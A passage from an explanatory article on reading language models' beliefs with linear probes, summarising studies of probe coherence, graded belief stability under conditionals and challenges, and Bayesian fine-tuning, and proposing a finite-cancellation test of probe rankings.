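On text quality and common-sense reasoning, these probes agreed with human judgments better than prompting did in almost every case, across models from 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. A version without labels also beat prompting for all but the smallest model. One task was to judge which of two endings was more consistent with a story, which is close to judging which is more likely. To study comparative belief, one could ask a model which of two propositions is more likely to be true and use its choices as labels.

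A researcher could use Maiya and colleagues' design to test whether a model's comparisons are transitive, because the model processes both items together and the probe's readings can form a cycle. Probes that score each item separately can't test this, since separate scores always produce a transitive ranking.

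## Tests of probe readings against the laws of probability

A probe's ranking can be transitive while its readings break other laws of probability. For example, its reading for a claim may not be consistent with its reading for the same claim given some condition.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes for coherence, along with the three other standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed (accuracy, uniformity and use). They probed the residual stream, which is the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, and individual attention heads, which are the units within a layer that each move information between tokens.

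Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training probes on varied data yielded truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. Calibrated probes and tests across datasets showed only "moderate" coherence. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They think the results support ascribing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

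Moderate coherence could mean that the readings violate every law of probability slightly, or that they satisfy most of the laws and violate a few badly. In either case, the readings might or might not be in a sensible order.

### Reading conditional belief

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) report figures for one precise version of coherence in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They studied 12 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the definitions of words. Each domain had about 7,000 to 8,500 statements. Some statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", were about invented things, on which a model should have no opinion.

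Their probe gives each statement three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither", which sum to 1. A statement counts as believed if "true" has the highest probability, as disbelieved if "false" does, and as suspended if "neither" does. They set the Lockean threshold at the lowest "true" probability among the believed statements. This threshold ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, depending on the model and domain. One borderline statement can therefore set the threshold for more than 600 beliefs.

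A second probe reads sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a belief and x is any other statement that the model doesn't disbelieve. The training labels follow the Cooper–Cantwell truth table, in which the conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. The probe's "true" reading for the whole sentence is the estimate of the model's probability for P given x. There were 29.7 million pairs of P and x across all models and domains.

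### Graded stability

In Leitgeb's stability theory, a single exception makes a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues instead define the graded stability of P as the share of statements x for which the reading for "Given x, P" stays above the threshold. If the reading stays above the threshold for 800 of 1,000 statements, the stability of P is 0.80.

| Domain | Mean stability (median across models) | Variation in stability predicted by the belief reading alone | Median distance from coherence |
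|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% | 0.015 |
| Medical indications | 0.71 | 39% | 0.052 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 47% | 0.062 |

Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The strength of a model's belief in a statement predicted less than half of the variation in stability. The models tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable given how strongly they were believed, although the correlations were weak, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. Dies and colleagues note that this agreement could come from the statements or the shared method of measurement, rather than from how the models' beliefs are connected.

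Most of the conditions are irrelevant to the beliefs. For example, learning that Surat is in India should not change anyone's view of where Palembang is. Leitgeb's theory covers everything compatible with a belief, including evidence against it. A low score mostly shows that unrelated text can change the probe's reading.

The score depends only on the order of the threshold and the conditional readings, since applying the same strictly increasing transformation to both would leave every score unchanged. But the two come from different probes, so comparing them requires the probes' calibrated scales to agree.

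### What coherence requires

Write T, F and N for the three readings. Dies and colleagues prove that the readings for P, x and "Given x, P" fit together exactly when they satisfy four inequalities:

T(P given x) ≤ T(P)
F(P given x) ≤ F(P)
F(x) ≤ N(P given x)
N(P given x) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

The truth table shows why these are necessary. The conditional is "neither" when x is false and otherwise has the same value as P, so it is true only when P is true and false only when P is false.

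To show that the inequalities are also sufficient, they build a table with a probability for each combination of the statuses of x and P. In the row where x is false, the entries for P being true, false and neither are T(P) − T(P given x), F(P) − F(P given x) and N(P) + F(x) − N(P given x). The inequalities ensure that none of these is negative. They then divide the remaining probability between the rows for "x is true" and "x is neither" in proportion to T(x) and N(x).

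If every statement had to be true or false, T(P given x) would be the probability of "x and P". The first inequality is then the rule that a conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts. The inequality also shows that T(P given x) is not an ordinary conditional probability, which can be higher than the probability of P.

Suppose the readings for P are 0.80 true, 0.15 false and 0.05 neither, and F(x) is 0.04. Readings of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08 for the conditional satisfy all four inequalities. Readings of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13 break the second and fourth. Since each set of readings sums to 1, these two inequalities together imply that

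T(P given x) ≥ T(P) − F(x).

A coherent reading for the conditional must lie between 0.76 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.50, P could become unstable only if F(x) were at least 0.30. Dies and colleagues point out that F(x) is often small, because the model does not disbelieve x. Much of the instability they measured is therefore probably incoherence, except where beliefs were already close to the threshold.

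No more than 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model in any domain. This is unsurprising, because a small F(x) leaves only a narrow range for the conditional reading. Depending on the model and domain, 45% to 94% of pairs broke the second inequality, 68% to 97% broke the fourth, and only 2% to 13% broke the first. Adding "Given x" therefore tended to move probability from "true" to "false" and "neither".

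Because exact coherence is so rare, Dies and colleagues also measure the distance to the nearest coherent readings. They find the smallest changes to the nine readings for P, x and the conditional that would satisfy the inequalities, and report the root mean square of those changes. The median distances in the table are between 0.015 and 0.062. A single reading may need a larger change than this average. Since each set of three must still sum to 1, one reading can change by at most √6 (about 2.4) times the distance. At a distance of 0.062, one reading could change by up to 15 percentage points.

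### Changing the order or the method

Dies and colleagues also trained a probe on the sentence "x and P" to assign a probability to each of the nine combinations of statuses. From these probabilities they calculated how likely the conditional was to be true, assuming that it was either true or false. They then trained another probe on "P and x". Reversing the order changed the conditional probabilities and the stability scores, by amounts that varied greatly between models and domains.

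Any probability function gives "x and P" and "P and x" the same number. But Dies and colleagues warn against concluding from the differing readings that the models have order-sensitive beliefs, because a model produces different activations for the two sentences and nothing in its training requires a probe to give them the same reading. Each order also had its own probe, so some of the difference may come from fitting the probes. Whatever the cause, the readings don't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that sentences with the same meaning get the same reading.

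Changing the method affected the stability scores greatly and their ranking less. With the "x and P" probe, scores were close to 1 in all three domains, which reduced the gap between cities and the other domains. The two methods still largely agreed on which beliefs were more stable, with median rank correlations of 0.78 for cities, 0.81 for medicine and 0.71 for definitions. Dies and colleagues conclude that relative stability is more reproducible than its numerical scale.

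### Stability under challenge

Graded stability should predict some of the model's behaviour if it measures more than a quirk of the probe. Dies and colleagues asked the models whether each statement was true or false, then challenged the answer three times with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?" They recorded the probability of the original answer after each challenge and averaged the absolute changes. To separate stability from strength of belief, they compared pairs of beliefs with nearly equal "true" readings.

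The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The median difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the domain. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. Because the 12 models judged statements from the same datasets, the agreement among these results is weaker evidence than agreement among 36 separate experiments would be. The pattern was weaker with the "x and P" probe, where the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 26 combinations.

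### The right choice with the wrong distribution

For most beliefs, nobody knows what credence a probe ought to find. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that provides a standard for comparison. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, who then reveals which one she prefers. Her preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price stay the same throughout. An ideal Bayesian assistant can use her choices to calculate a probability for each of five possible strengths of each preference.

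The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the users' actual choices. Linear probes read a distribution over the five strengths of each preference from the models' activations. The mismatch between these distributions and the ideal assistant's, measured by KL divergence (0 for identical distributions), was 0.25 for the version trained on recommendations and 0.40 for the version trained on users' choices.

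The probes did worse when some of the user's choices were random. The ideal assistant became less certain, but the probe readings stayed too sharp. For the version that had learned from the assistant, the divergence was 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. The divergence rose in the upper layers, even though a separate probe for flight choice still identified the assistant's top-ranked flight well there.

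Tsvilodub and colleagues reduced the divergence to 0.083 and 0.059 by raising each probability to a power of about 0.2 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This would change readings of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. The order stays the same, so changing the scale alone removed most of the error. The improvement doesn't prove that the order was right, because flattening any distribution brings it closer to a flat target. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect a fault in the probes, which they had trained only on conversations without random choices.

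The model's own output had a similar problem. The model recommended the same flight as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, but gave its recommendation an average probability of 0.74, compared with the ideal assistant's 0.46.

The belief readings contained some useful quantitative information. When the researchers used them to calculate the expected value of each flight, the flight with the highest expected value matched the assistant's recommendation 86% of the time. A ranking of the beliefs by strength would not have been enough for this calculation. However, the error in a belief reading did not predict the error in the model's choice probabilities.

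The researchers also replaced some of the model's activations with typical activations for a strong preference. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's choice to change or keep its recommendation matched what the assistant would have done with 77% balanced accuracy, where never changing would score 50%. In the upper layers, the replacement had no useful effect even though a probe could still read the belief there, so a probe can sometimes read a belief that the model is not using.

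### Near coherence with the wrong order

A set of readings can have a coherent or an incoherent order whether its distance from coherence is small or large. Both columns below give possible readings for the three causes of the power cut, and the first contains the readings from the original example.

| Proposition | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.36 |
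| C | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| B or C | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| A or C | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| A or B | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Distance from nearest probability function | 0.38 | 0.008 |
| Does any probability function fit the order? | Yes | No |

The second probe's readings are within 0.01 of a probability function with A at 0.37, B at 0.37 and C at 0.26. But they rank A above B and "B or C" above "A or C", which violates quasi-additivity. Small errors can cause such violations whenever two propositions are close in probability.

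If language models have only comparative beliefs, the first probe may be reading them correctly and the second may not, yet a distance measure would still rank the second higher. A researcher interested in credences might reasonably prefer the second probe too, since its numbers need almost no correction. Reporting both the distance and the number of reversed comparisons would help researchers studying either credences or comparative beliefs.

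### Pairs that cannot all fit together

Dies and colleagues tested each pair of statements separately and note that passing such tests does not show that one probability function fits all the readings. For example, suppose a probe gives each of A, B and C readings of 0.5 for "true" and 0.5 for "false". For conditionals such as "Given A, B", it gives 0 for "true", 0.5 for "false" and 0.5 for "neither".

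Each pair satisfies all four inequalities exactly. A and B fit together if exactly one of them is true, and so do B and C, and A and C. But this cannot hold for all three pairs at once, because if B always has the opposite truth value to A, and C to B, then A and C must have the same truth value. The average distance from coherence would be zero, although no probability function fits the full set of readings.

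### Testing finite cancellation on a probe

Dies and colleagues did not test their readings for finite cancellation, and it is unclear whether anyone has done this with a probe. Such a test needs at least five possibilities to go beyond quasi-additivity. It could work as follows:

1. Give the model a story in which a power cut has exactly one of five possible causes, with some evidence about each.
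2. Write a sentence for each of the 30 combinations other than the impossible and certain ones, such as "The cause was 1 or 3". Include versions with the causes in a different order.
3. Score all the sentences with one probe and average the scores for each combination. The scores need no calibration because the test uses only their order.
4. Check quasi-additivity. There are 90 comparisons between combinations with no cause in common, and they determine 195 further comparisons between combinations that overlap.
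5. Run the linear program for finite cancellation on the whole ranking to find any conflicting comparisons.

Noise would be the main difficulty. Under some coherent probabilities, all four comparisons in the five-cause example are ties. If noise broke each tie independently and at random, all four would go the forbidden way one time in 16, and all four would go the opposite way, which is equally incoherent, just as often. A probe would then fail the test one time in eight even if the model's probabilities were coherent.

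A tester could leave out any comparison whose scores differ by less than the usual variation between wordings. The test would still work on the remaining comparisons because Mierzewski's theorem covers incomplete lists. The tester could also add realistic noise to a known probability function and count how often the resulting scores fail the test. The probe's failures would be evidence of incoherence only if they were more frequent than the failures of these noisy scores.

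A higher failure rate could still come from the probe rather than the model, for instance if the probe was trained on simple sentences and gave wrong readings for sentences containing "or". To check, the tester could ask the model directly about the conflicting comparisons. If the model's answers were incoherent in the same way, the probe would be less likely to be the only cause.
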